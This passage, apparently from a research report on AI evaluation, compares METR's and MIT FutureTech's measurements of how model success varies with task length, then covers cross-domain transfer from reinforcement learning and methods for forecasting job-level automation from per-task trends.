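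5. Train several copies with different seeds, at least at the smaller sizes. If a fifth of training runs would succeed at some size, five runs still have a 33% chance of all failing, and ten have an 11% chance. Asking one trained model the same question many times is not a substitute, because it measures variation in that model's answers and not in training.

6. Write down a forecast for the next model before testing it, with a range and the method used to produce it. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, which predicted jumps better than a single S-shaped curve did. But they used past results to choose the difficulty groups and thresholds, so the method still needs testing on new models. Forecasts based on training loss can also fail. Elhady and colleagues trained two versions of a model that predicted text in a new language almost equally well, yet their scores on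 multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points.

7. Call the gain abrupt only if the new score is well above the forecast range under more than one scoring rule, and models close on either side of the jump confirm it. If repeated training runs split into two clusters, report the share that succeed at each size as well as the average score.

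## Testing whether gains reach short and long tasks alike

A new model might fix more small bugs but still fail at projects that take a person a week, or it might get better at both. To find out which, researchers can plot the success rate against the time each task takes a person, then see how the curve moves as new models come out. METR did this for software tasks, and the research group MIT FutureTech did it for text-based work from across the US labour market. Both fitted the same kind of curve, but METR's falls steeply as tasks get longer, while MIT's is nearly flat.

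### METR's software tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 software and research tasks. Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps that take a developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research projects that take eight hours each.

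Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time. Programs scored all the work. For tasks with a range of possible scores, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark based on human performance. Each model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a separate logistic curve to each model's results.

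The curves' average slope is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, so each doubling raises the odds of failure by about 80%. Kwa and colleagues also found that models' time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, which fits that slope.

### MIT's workplace tasks

Mertens and colleagues started from the task statements in O*NET and built their data in four steps.

1. GPT-4 judged which of 18,786 tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10%, and kept 11,768 of them.
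2. GPT-5 wrote six items for each task. Each item was about 150 words long and had to contain everything needed to do the work. GPT-5 then checked that a text answer would be enough.
3. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.
4. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the item was realistic, rated answers from five of the models without being told that AI had written them, and reported how long the item would take a person.

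The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 items, with 60,845 ratings. Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how they thought a manager would see it. Answers rated 4 to 6 were useful after editing. An answer rated 7 met the minimum standard without edits, one rated 8 matched an average worker's, and one rated 9 was better than that. Mertens and colleagues counted 7 or above as success. Models succeeded 60% of the time and scored 9 on 27% of answers. The median item would take a person 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ranged from half an hour to 25 hours.

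These ratings produced the slope mentioned earlier, a fall of 0.27 in log-odds for every tenfold increase in length. The table shows MIT's fitted curve beside an imaginary one with the same success rate on one-hour tasks but METR's slope. It also shows where each curve would be if the log-odds rose by 0.41 at every length, the amount the best models in MIT's data gained in a year.

| Time the task takes a person | MIT's slope | A year later | METR's slope | A year later |
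|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 77% | 93% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 72% | 63% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 69% | 34% | 44% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 63% | 7% | 10% |

Mertens and colleagues call the steep curve "crashing waves" and the flat curve "rising tides". On a steep curve, models nearly always succeed at short tasks and nearly always fail at long ones, so most of the visible improvement is on tasks of intermediate length. As models get better, the improvement shifts to longer tasks, like a wave reaching one group of workers after another. On a flat curve, success rates rise by a similar number of percentage points at every task length.

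### Newer models and larger models

Mertens and colleagues compared models from 2023 and 2024 with models from 2025. They also compared models that have more than 100 billion parameters with smaller ones. These success rates come from their fitted curves.

| Comparison | 10-minute tasks | 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older to newer models | 63% to 71% | 51% to 60% |
| Smaller to larger models | 63% to 73% | 53% to 60% |

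Newer models were better by about 0.37 in log-odds on both short and long tasks. This gain is unlikely to differ by more than about 0.06 for each tenfold increase in task length. Larger models had an advantage of 0.44 on ten-minute tasks and a smaller but still fair-sized advantage of 0.28 on ten-hour tasks.

Newer models are often larger, so Mertens and colleagues also estimated the effects of release date and size together. The advantage of newer models on one-hour tasks fell from 0.37 to 0.30, and it still didn't vary significantly with task length. They suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine shorter pieces of work, which a larger model doesn't get automatically.

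METR also found that the slope relating success to task length was about the same for weaker and stronger models. In a later analysis of its statistical methods, METR (2026) withheld groups of similar tasks and predicted each model's results on them. The predictions were best when METR gave every model the same slope, which assumes that a better model gains the same log-odds of success at every task length.

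Gains measured in log-odds were about the same for short and long tasks in both studies. The studies differ on how much harder long tasks are than short ones for any given model.

### Differences between kinds of job

MIT's slope of success against task length varies between O*NET's 22 job families. In half of them, the log-odds of success fell significantly as tasks got longer, by 0.14 to 0.39 for each tenfold increase in length. In the other half, any effect of length was too small to detect.

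| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5,235 | 64.9% | −0.06 | −0.20 to 0.08 |
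| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | +0.07 | −0.32 to 0.46 |

The healthcare result is good evidence of a flatter curve than in computing. The legal slope could be anywhere from as steep as engineering's to sloping the other way. Small samples also produced extreme slopes in the study's first version, from March 2026, in which Mertens and colleagues reported slopes as steep as −0.93 from about 17,000 ratings. In the later version, with more than three times as much data, the steepest slope is −0.39.

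### Why the doubling times can't be compared

A tenfold increase in length is 3.32 doublings, so MIT's slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is only 0.08 per doubling.

| Slope | Per doubling | Per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, all models | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| MIT, best models of each period | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| MIT, steepest job family | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Level below which METR distrusts a time horizon | 0.25 | 0.83 |
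| METR's software tasks | 0.6 | 2.0 |

All of MIT's slopes are well below METR's cut-off, so by METR's standard a time horizon calculated from MIT's data wouldn't mean much. For example, MIT's overall curve gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours but an 80% horizon of about 2.5 seconds, far shorter than nearly any task in the survey. On METR's tasks, the two horizons differ by a factor of about five.

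A doubling time is even easier to misread. When tasks double in length, the log-odds of success fall by the slope, so a model has to gain that much to do as well on the longer tasks as its predecessor did on the shorter ones. Therefore

doubling time in years = slope per doubling / log-odds gained per year

For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.093 per doubling of task length and a gain of 0.411 a year. Dividing the slope by the gain gives a doubling time of 0.23 years, matching their published figure of 2.7 months. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of about 17.5 months. A flat slope makes the doubling time short because a small improvement is enough to match the old success rate on much longer tasks.

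Comparing the published doubling times can therefore give the wrong answer about which kind of work is improving faster. MIT's doubling time is 2.7 months, shorter than the 131 days, or 4.3 months, that METR measured for models since 2023. But at a slope of 0.6, METR's doubling time means a gain of about 1.7 in log-odds a year, roughly four times MIT's 0.41. Log-odds from automatic tests and from workers' ratings aren't perfectly comparable either, but a fourfold gap in the opposite direction is enough to rule out treating the shorter doubling time as proof of faster improvement.

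The yearly gain also determines how suddenly a worker would see AI master a particular task. Success on a task would rise from 12% to 88% in about 2.4 years at a gain of 1.7 a year, but would take almost ten years at 0.41. These times don't depend on the slope. If models gained 1.7 a year on a flat curve, nearly all tasks would go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within the same few years.

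Horizons estimated from a flat curve also change a lot when new data comes in. In March 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the best models of spring 2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of three to four hours. The equation in the July version of their paper puts that length at about 30 hours, although the estimated success rate on a 3.5-hour task rose only from about 50% to 57%. Between the versions, the horizon's doubling time fell from 3.8 months to 2.7, while the time for failure rates to halve changed much less, from 2.4–3.2 years to 2.2–2.8 years.

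Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which rose 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. Their projection to 2030 also uses the yearly gain in log-odds.

### Why the slopes differ

Unlike MIT's tasks, some of METR's take only a few seconds, and good models almost never fail these. Mertens and colleagues checked whether this difference matters by refitting METR's data without the shortest tasks. The slope changed only slightly, from −1.08 to −0.99. They don't state the unit, but they compare these figures directly with their own slope per tenfold increase.

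That would make their estimate for METR's tasks about half of METR's own average of 2.0. One possible reason is that they fitted a single curve to all the models, as they did in their main analysis. The models METR tested had horizons from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. On a five-minute task, the weakest nearly always fail and the strongest nearly always succeed, so a curve averaged over all of them falls more gradually than any one model's. Even the lower estimate gives a curve four times as steep as MIT's.

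METR's slope does depend on length in another way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks, using a curve that could bend. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain MIT's result, because about 90% of MIT's items take at least 30 minutes, and METR's tasks do get harder with length in that range.

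METR's curves may even be too shallow. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted logistic curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved.

**Pooling different models.** Averaging across models doesn't explain why MIT's curve is flat. Mertens and colleagues fitted each model separately, and with few exceptions the curves were no steeper than the pooled one. Pooling occupations doesn't explain it either, because the slope became even flatter (−0.17) when they compared only tasks within the same occupation. Part of the original slope came from occupations such as engineering, which have longer tasks and lower success rates.

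If workers misjudge how long tasks take, some short tasks are counted as long ones and the curve flattens. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by assuming a true slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to their workers' reported times until the slope flattened to −0.27. The median error had to be a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

The simulation overestimates how large the errors must be to shrink the slope from 1.08 to 0.27, because it treats the reported times as correct before adding errors. The reported times already contain errors, so the true lengths must vary less than the reported ones. As a rough rule, errors multiply the slope by the share of the variation in reported times (on a logarithmic scale) that is real. Three-quarters of the variation would therefore have to be error to shrink the slope that much. Since the middle 80% of reported times cover a 50-fold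 range, the median error would be a factor of about 2.4.

An error of that size is possible. METR compared its researchers' estimates of task length with the times people took and found that 80% were within a factor of four. That implies a median error of a factor of about two. If MIT's workers were equally accurate, MIT's true slope would be about 0.5 per tenfold increase, still only a quarter of METR's average. The true doubling time would also be about five months instead of 2.7, because these errors flatten the slope without reducing the yearly gain. Asking several workers to time the same items would show how large the errors are.

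**Errors in the ratings.** Inconsistent ratings flatten a curve by pulling success rates towards the middle. But to make METR's steep curve as flat as MIT's, workers would have to give the wrong verdict about 40% of the time, which is close to guessing. Carelessness doesn't seem to be a problem, since the slope was −0.267 among workers who passed all four attention checks and −0.272 among those who failed one. Until February 2026, workers saw the five answers in a fixed order. The slope was −0.36 for those ratings and −0.24 for ratings with a random order, so the better procedure, random ordering, produced the flatter curve.

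Attention checks would not catch honest disagreement between experienced workers, and that disagreement could combine with errors in their time estimates. If 15% of verdicts were wrong and workers' time estimates were as accurate as those of METR's researchers, the true slope would be about 0.8 per tenfold increase. That would close a large part of the gap with Mertens and colleagues' estimate for METR's tasks, but less than a third of the gap with METR's own estimate.

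**Screening by GPT-4.** GPT-4 removed 37% of O*NET tasks before the study began, and later checks excluded work that needs more than a text answer. This could flatten the curve of success against task length if long tasks are more likely to need files, site visits or conversations. Suppose models succeed at 65% of tasks that suit a text answer and 10% of those that don't, and that 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones are suitable. Success would then fall from about 60% on all short tasks to 38% on all long ones. If screening removed every unsuitable task and no others, success would be 65% on both. Researchers could test this by running AI agents with files and tools on a sample of the rejected tasks.

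Mertens and colleagues think the most important reason their results differ from METR's may be that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while theirs are more open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills. Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because MIT's computer and mathematical tasks have a slope of only −0.29.

The form of the work could matter more. METR excludes long tasks that people could divide into independent pieces, so its long tasks tend to be chains of steps in which one mistake can ruin everything after it. An O*NET task can be long just because it involves many similar pieces.

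MIT's items also require about the same amount of output however long the task takes a worker. A worker might say that a staffing plan takes 20 hours, mostly spent collecting figures and talking to managers. The item supplies that information in about 150 words, and the model writes a page or so. Mertens and colleagues point out that the 700-word limit should hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper, and 84% of answers were under 600 words anyway. But if the item already supplies the results of most of the time-consuming work, the model has much less to do than the reported time suggests.

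Data on real use falls between the two studies. Anthropic compared Claude's success on tasks people gave it with the time each task would take a person. According to The Decoder, requests sent through Anthropic's API succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks under an hour and 45% on tasks over five hours. If typical tasks in those groups take half an hour and eight hours, the slope is about 0.5 per tenfold increase in task length. This estimate is rough because Claude itself judged both the success and the length of each task, and people may avoid giving it long tasks they expect it to fail.

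The range of task lengths and the pooling of models explain little of the gap. Errors in the reported times probably explain some of it, and the rest more likely comes from how each team chose and wrote its tasks. The most direct test would be to evaluate some of METR's tasks with MIT's procedure, with workers estimating the times and rating the results, and see whether the curve stays steep.

### Gains that a length curve can hide

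Even if MIT's slope is exactly right, progress could still be concentrated in some other way. Each point on the curve averages success over many different tasks, so the average can rise at every length even if AI has improved on only some of them.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent might have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human-equivalent work. Its success rate would then halve each time a task got longer by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on tasks that involve reading diagrams and 100 hours on all others, and that half the tasks of every length involve diagrams. A new model then raises the half-life on diagram tasks to ten hours and changes nothing else.

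| Length | Diagram tasks | Other tasks | Average | Average with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 99% | 75% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 97% | 52% | 87% |
| 16 hours | 0% | 90% | 45% | 61% |

The average rises at all three lengths, although the new model is no better at half the tasks. The old model's average falls by only seven points between 4 and 16 hours, because at 4 hours it already fails nearly all the diagram tasks, and the tasks it can still do hardly get harder with length.

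The same problem affects the half-life theory. Later analyses found that agents' chance of failing seemed to decline as a task went on, and Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the rate were constant within each task. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help separate the two explanations, which a curve of success against task length can't do.

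METR has those repeated attempts, and they show that models other than GPT-5 also tended to pass a task every time or fail it every time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each model's chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% of sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. MIT's data can't support the same check, because it has only about nine ratings per task, spread over 41 models. That is also far too few to plot a separate progress curve for each task, so the data can't show whether performance on any one task improved suddenly.

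Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, so progress was probably not confined to, say, office work. But improvement in a single ability could produce gains across many occupations. If newer models had mainly become better at following detailed instructions, they would succeed more often at the tasks of nurses, lawyers and sales staff.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

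An analyst with MIT's data could do the same by scoring each item on the demands it makes, as Zhou and colleagues do with ADeLe, and comparing the gains at each level of each demand. Nguyen and Fithian note that when human time predicts difficulty poorly, either difficulty is hard to predict or researchers haven't yet found the right predictor. If success in MIT's data fell steeply as items required more specialist knowledge, for example, the ratings that now look like a rising tide could show a wave, with gains reaching tasks that need common knowledge before those that need rare knowledge.

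## Finding out why a gain spreads or stays local

When a new model does better on dozens of tasks at once, one improvement may have spread to all of them, or the developer may have made dozens of separate improvements. An improvement that spreads is more likely to also help with tasks that nobody has worked on yet.

### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the contingent case, each ability takes its own work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for many abilities at once. AlphaGo looks like an example of the contingent case, because it played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later language models seem closer to the deep case,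 because they learned only to predict text from the web and still overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

As the earlier example of two companies showed, either kind of work can produce the same general factor. If a developer tracks its models' scores in ten subjects, the two explanations predict different results only when something unusual happens.

| What happens | One underlying ability | Separate work on each skill |
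|---|---|---|
| A normal release | All ten scores rise | All ten scores rise |
| The developer trains on one subject only | All ten scores rise | One score rises |
| Someone tests an eleventh skill that nobody trained for | It has risen too | It hasn't moved |

Epoch AI points out that if the contingent explanation is right, developers have to pay for every point on every benchmark, and progress stays broad only while they can afford to keep paying. Developers spend heavily on specialised training material, which fits that explanation, but they might buy it even if the skills models learn from it spread widely.

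### Training on one subject and testing the others

Researchers can create the case in the second row of the table themselves by training a small open model on one subject. Most of the recent experiments use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded.

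Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no training beyond predicting text. They trained one copy on maths problems by reinforcement learning. They trained other copies by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means imitating worked solutions, which here came from a larger model. The table shows results for the fine-tuned copy that imitated the longer, more deliberate solutions.

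| Benchmark | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

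The two copies ended up almost equally good at contest maths, but one also improved at programming while the other got worse. A maths score alone therefore can't show whether a gain has spread. Huan and colleagues found a similar split among more than 20 published models, where the training method predicted how far gains spread more consistently than model size did.

Training on other tasks can also improve maths. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised on ordinary chat requests, with a second model rating its replies and no answer key. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% reached by a copy trained on maths. Maths training also raised the score on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, from 58.5% to 82.9%, but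 the score on GPQA Diamond stayed at 43.4%.

Chat training improved conversation much more than maths training did. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after maths training and to 61.2% after chat training. It kept rising as Yin and colleagues added chat prompts, whereas maths and code made most of their gains within the first 1,000 prompts. The quick gains in maths and code look more like training bringing out skills the model already had than teaching it new ones.

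In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) suggest why some skills are so easy to draw out. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from one of six subjects at a time. Maths, code and science improved even when the models were trained on another subject. Logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved little unless the models were trained on examples of them. Cheng and colleagues think the difference arose because the models' earlier training included a great deal of maths, code and science. Even in those subjects, training on other subjects helped less on the hardest tests than on the easier ones.

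On this account, whether a gain spreads depends partly on what the model learned earlier. A developer might improve a model's school maths through any reasoning practice, with little or no extra maths training, but have to train it specifically on logic grids to improve at those.

### What got worse

Training on one subject can also lower performance on others. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of maths problems with mostly hard ones, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

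*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with the versions they started from. Reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects the models had trained on and lowered them by an average of 3.2 points in other subjects. Both averages depend on a few models. The average change in other subjects becomes a gain of about 1.3 points if the three largest losses are left out, and the average improvement in the training subjects disappears without the two largest gains.

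Hu and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence. Using 40,000 problems per subject, they found that maths training helped with code but lowered scores on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Training on knowledge questions raised maths scores but lowered scores on other knowledge questions. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so it may have had fewer easy gains left than the untrained models that Huan and Yin used. This could explain part of the disagreement.

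The starting model matters in other experiments too. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on practice problems generated by programs. After training on generated maths problems, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the existing MATH benchmark, while a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. Training the Qwen model on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training it on algebra instead slightly lowered its score on abstract grid puzzles, from 6.5% to 4.2%.

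In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that act over many steps. They gave a Llama model some initial training, then trained a separate copy in each of four settings: a simulated shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a simulated house and a simulated laboratory. Each copy's score rose in the setting it trained in but fell in all three of the others.

The laboratory involves much the same handling of objects as the house, but training in the house lowered laboratory scores from 18.0% to 10.0%. Training in the shop or on the puzzle lowered them less, to 13.8% and 13.0% respectively. How alike two tasks look to people may therefore be a poor guide to whether a gain on one will spread to the other.

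Some of the damage was avoidable. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during shop training, its score in the house rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the 21.9% it had before that training, and its gain in the shop hardly changed. Developers could use this method to spread gains further without buying data for each new setting.

These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family. They show that a gain can either spread or stay local, but their percentages are poor estimates of how the same training would affect a leading model.

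### Learning the subject or learning the test

Some apparent transfer is only a model learning how to present its answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on MATH500 rose from 13% to 65% after it was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims.

An initial stage of imitation produced 42 of those 52 points, and reinforcement learning added the last ten. *Counterexample Generation* attributes the low starting score largely to the model not putting its answers in the required form.

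An apparent loss can have the same cause. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles and then tested it on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with three prompt layouts. It scored 3%, 52% and 64%. Anyone who used only the first layout would have concluded that training on puzzles had destroyed the model's ability to program.

The same model scored 0.3% on a set of logic grids before any of this training. Puzzle practice raised the score to between 31% and 35%, but code practice raised it to 31% and maths practice to about 20%, so most of the gain probably wasn't specific to puzzles. But three models built on the same Qwen model and trained on maths and science scored 1% or less on Cheng and colleagues' logic grids. The grids and scoring differed, so presentation could also explain some of that failure.

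One remedy is to let every model practise a task before testing it. Wang and Heckel (2026) do this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They first train each model on a single example with its answer. The model then practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded for giving the answer it gives most often. Before this practice, specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the lead almost vanished, although models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept an advantage.

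This practice may teach some maths as well as the format, so the result doesn't prove that the 27 points came only from familiarity with it. But it does show that the original model could gain most of those points with a little practice. Someone who uses the models as released still benefits from the extra training.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the idea more widely by fine-tuning every model on the same material for each benchmark. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, ordinary testing gave an average rank agreement of 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After the fine-tuning, the rankings agreed much better, and a single dimension almost fully described the table of scores.

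That is the best evidence here for the deep explanation, because models that respond well to preparation for one task also respond well to preparation for others. But someone still had to prepare them for each benchmark, as the contingent explanation predicts. Both explanations can be partly right if a general ability determines how much a model gains from preparation and developers choose what to prepare it for.

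Gains can also appear suddenly because some models have trained on more task-relevant data than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that reported cases of emergence, including some that the scoring rule couldn't explain, largely disappeared once every model had trained on the same relevant data.

### Claude's strengths and weaknesses

Developers' choices also show up in published scores. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) compared the general index scores of Anthropic's models with their scores on the software and maths indices. Most generations of Claude scored higher in software than their general scores would suggest, and Claude models tended to score lower in maths. The maths gap may be narrowing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. At the recent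 rate of 14 points a year, one point is less than a month of progress.

If a developer could only raise one general ability, it would be hard to explain why its models stayed relatively strong at software for several generations. That pattern counts against this strict version of the deep explanation, but not against a strong general ability with smaller specialities on top. Claude Fable 5.1's software score was three points above its general score, a gap equal to about two and a half months of progress, while the general index has risen by more than 30 points since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

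The indices compare models with one another, so Claude could also look weak in maths because Anthropic's competitors worked especially hard on it. Some models had as few as two benchmarks in a subject, which makes small gaps uncertain.

Even a real narrowing could have come either from Anthropic putting more work into maths or from a general improvement that helped maths more than other subjects. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* argues that companies concentrate on whatever is holding their models back, and gives maths as an example of a weakness that improved quickly once it became an obvious barrier. This supports the first explanation, but confirming it for Claude would require details of Anthropic's training.

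### Testing something unusual

Epoch AI proposes a more direct test, which is to build a benchmark for an unusual skill that no model has trained on and see whether scores follow the general factor. If one ability improves performance on all tasks, models with high general scores should do well even on a skill their developers never considered. The analyst would still need to adjust for release date, for the reasons given earlier.

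It is hard to know what is unusual for a model. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public figures on how much test material was in their training data, and outsiders can't measure it without access to that data.

Those figures wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because a developer can prepare a model for a test without copying any of its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a program that scores documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions, so developers can train on the top tenth. A search for copied questions might find nothing, even though the skill is now common in the model's training data.

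The choice of benchmarks could also bias the result. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get more attention. If analysts picked their unusual skill from those tests, they would be more likely to find one that doesn't follow the general factor.

Outsiders can establish little about why a model improved, as a disagreement about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows. The model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train it on security tasks, and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting independently. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) instead suggests that the skill came from reinforcement learning aimed at security. The first explanation would make the gain a striking case of transfer and the second an ordinary result of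 targeted training, but the model's security scores are consistent with both.

Researchers can avoid the secrecy by running the test on models with public training data, but they would still have to assume that leading models behave the same way.

### Attributing a gain

Suppose an older model named the missing clause in 40% of supply contracts and a new one does so in 70%. To find out why, it is best to start with two models that differ in only one respect, such as the same model before and after a stage of training. Companies rarely release such pairs. The next best option is to compare two sizes from one release, or one model run with different reasoning limits. Mertens and colleagues take a similar approach, with less control, when they separately compare newer models with older ones and larger models with smaller ones. Both models should get the same tools, instructions and a few examples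 of the required answer format.

The next step is to look for training data aimed at the task. Developers' technical reports sometimes list training subjects. If scores on a benchmark rise soon after it becomes public, but scores on a private test of the same skill don't, targeted practice is a likely cause. Finding contracts in the training data doesn't prove that they caused the gain, though, and finding no mention of them is weak evidence that they were absent.

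Outsiders can learn the most by testing close and distant variants of the task. The table gives invented results for three possible causes, using variants that were equally hard for the older model.

| Variant | Older model | New model learned the layout | New model learned contracts | New model learned to spot omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supply contracts, same layout | 40% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
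| Supply contracts, different layout and answer format | 40% | 42% | 68% | 69% |
| Leases with a missing clause | 40% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Building permit applications with a missing document | 40% | 41% | 43% | 65% |
| Contracts with two clauses that conflict | 40% | 41% | 60% | 44% |

The last two rows separate knowledge of contracts from skill at noticing what is missing. Without them, the two right-hand columns would look nearly the same.

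The analyst should choose the variants before seeing the new model's results and vary the task's demands as well as its subject. Liu and colleagues' house and laboratory looked like close variants, but practice in one made the model worse at the other. Each variant also needs enough items. With 100 separate items per variant, the margin of error on the difference between two scores near 50% is about 14 points, too wide to distinguish a gain that fades gradually with distance from one that stays level. With 400 items, it is about seven points.

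## Turning a task breakdown into a forecast

An analyst who has tracked each task in a job separately can use the results to forecast how well AI will do the whole job. This takes more data than extending a single average, but it shows which tasks are likely to limit AI's performance. The forecast also depends on how the analyst combines the tasks, so two analysts with identical curves for every task can still reach very different conclusions about the whole job.

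### Four steps

1. Choose the tasks and their weights before looking at any trends. Include the tasks AI does badly, because leaving them out inflates the total.
2. Fit a curve to each task. The simplest is a straight line in log-odds, with a starting level and a yearly gain. If each task has results from only a few models, the separate gains will be unreliable, so the analyst can fit a shared curve in which every task has its own starting level but the same gain. A compromise is to estimate separate gains and pull them towards the average, most strongly for tasks with the least data.
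3. Project each curve by adding the yearly gain, then convert the log-odds back to percentages. Repeat this with other plausible gains to get a range.
4. Combine the percentages. For the share of work AI could do, take a weighted average. For the chance that AI completes a whole job, calculate the chance that it succeeds at every task.

Suppose an accounts department has three tasks, and AI gains 1 unit of log-odds a year on each of the first two and 0.5 units a year on the third.

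| Task | Share of hours | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | 60% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Matching them to orders | 30% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Settling disputes with suppliers | 10% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| **Average, weighted by hours** | | **69%** | **88%** | **94%** |

Using a shared curve with a gain of 1 for every task would raise the two-year forecast for disputes from 27% to 50%. The average forecast would barely change, from 88% to 90%, so an analyst who checked only the average could easily miss the mistake.

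Choosing a shared gain also means taking a position on how widely progress spreads. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about whether recent gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming. Using the growth rate for programming to forecast progress in legal work means assuming that they will.

### From a time horizon to a share of work

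If an analyst has only a trend in time horizons, the spread of task lengths can turn it into a share of work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, does this for AI research with the formula

automated share = *F*(*h*)

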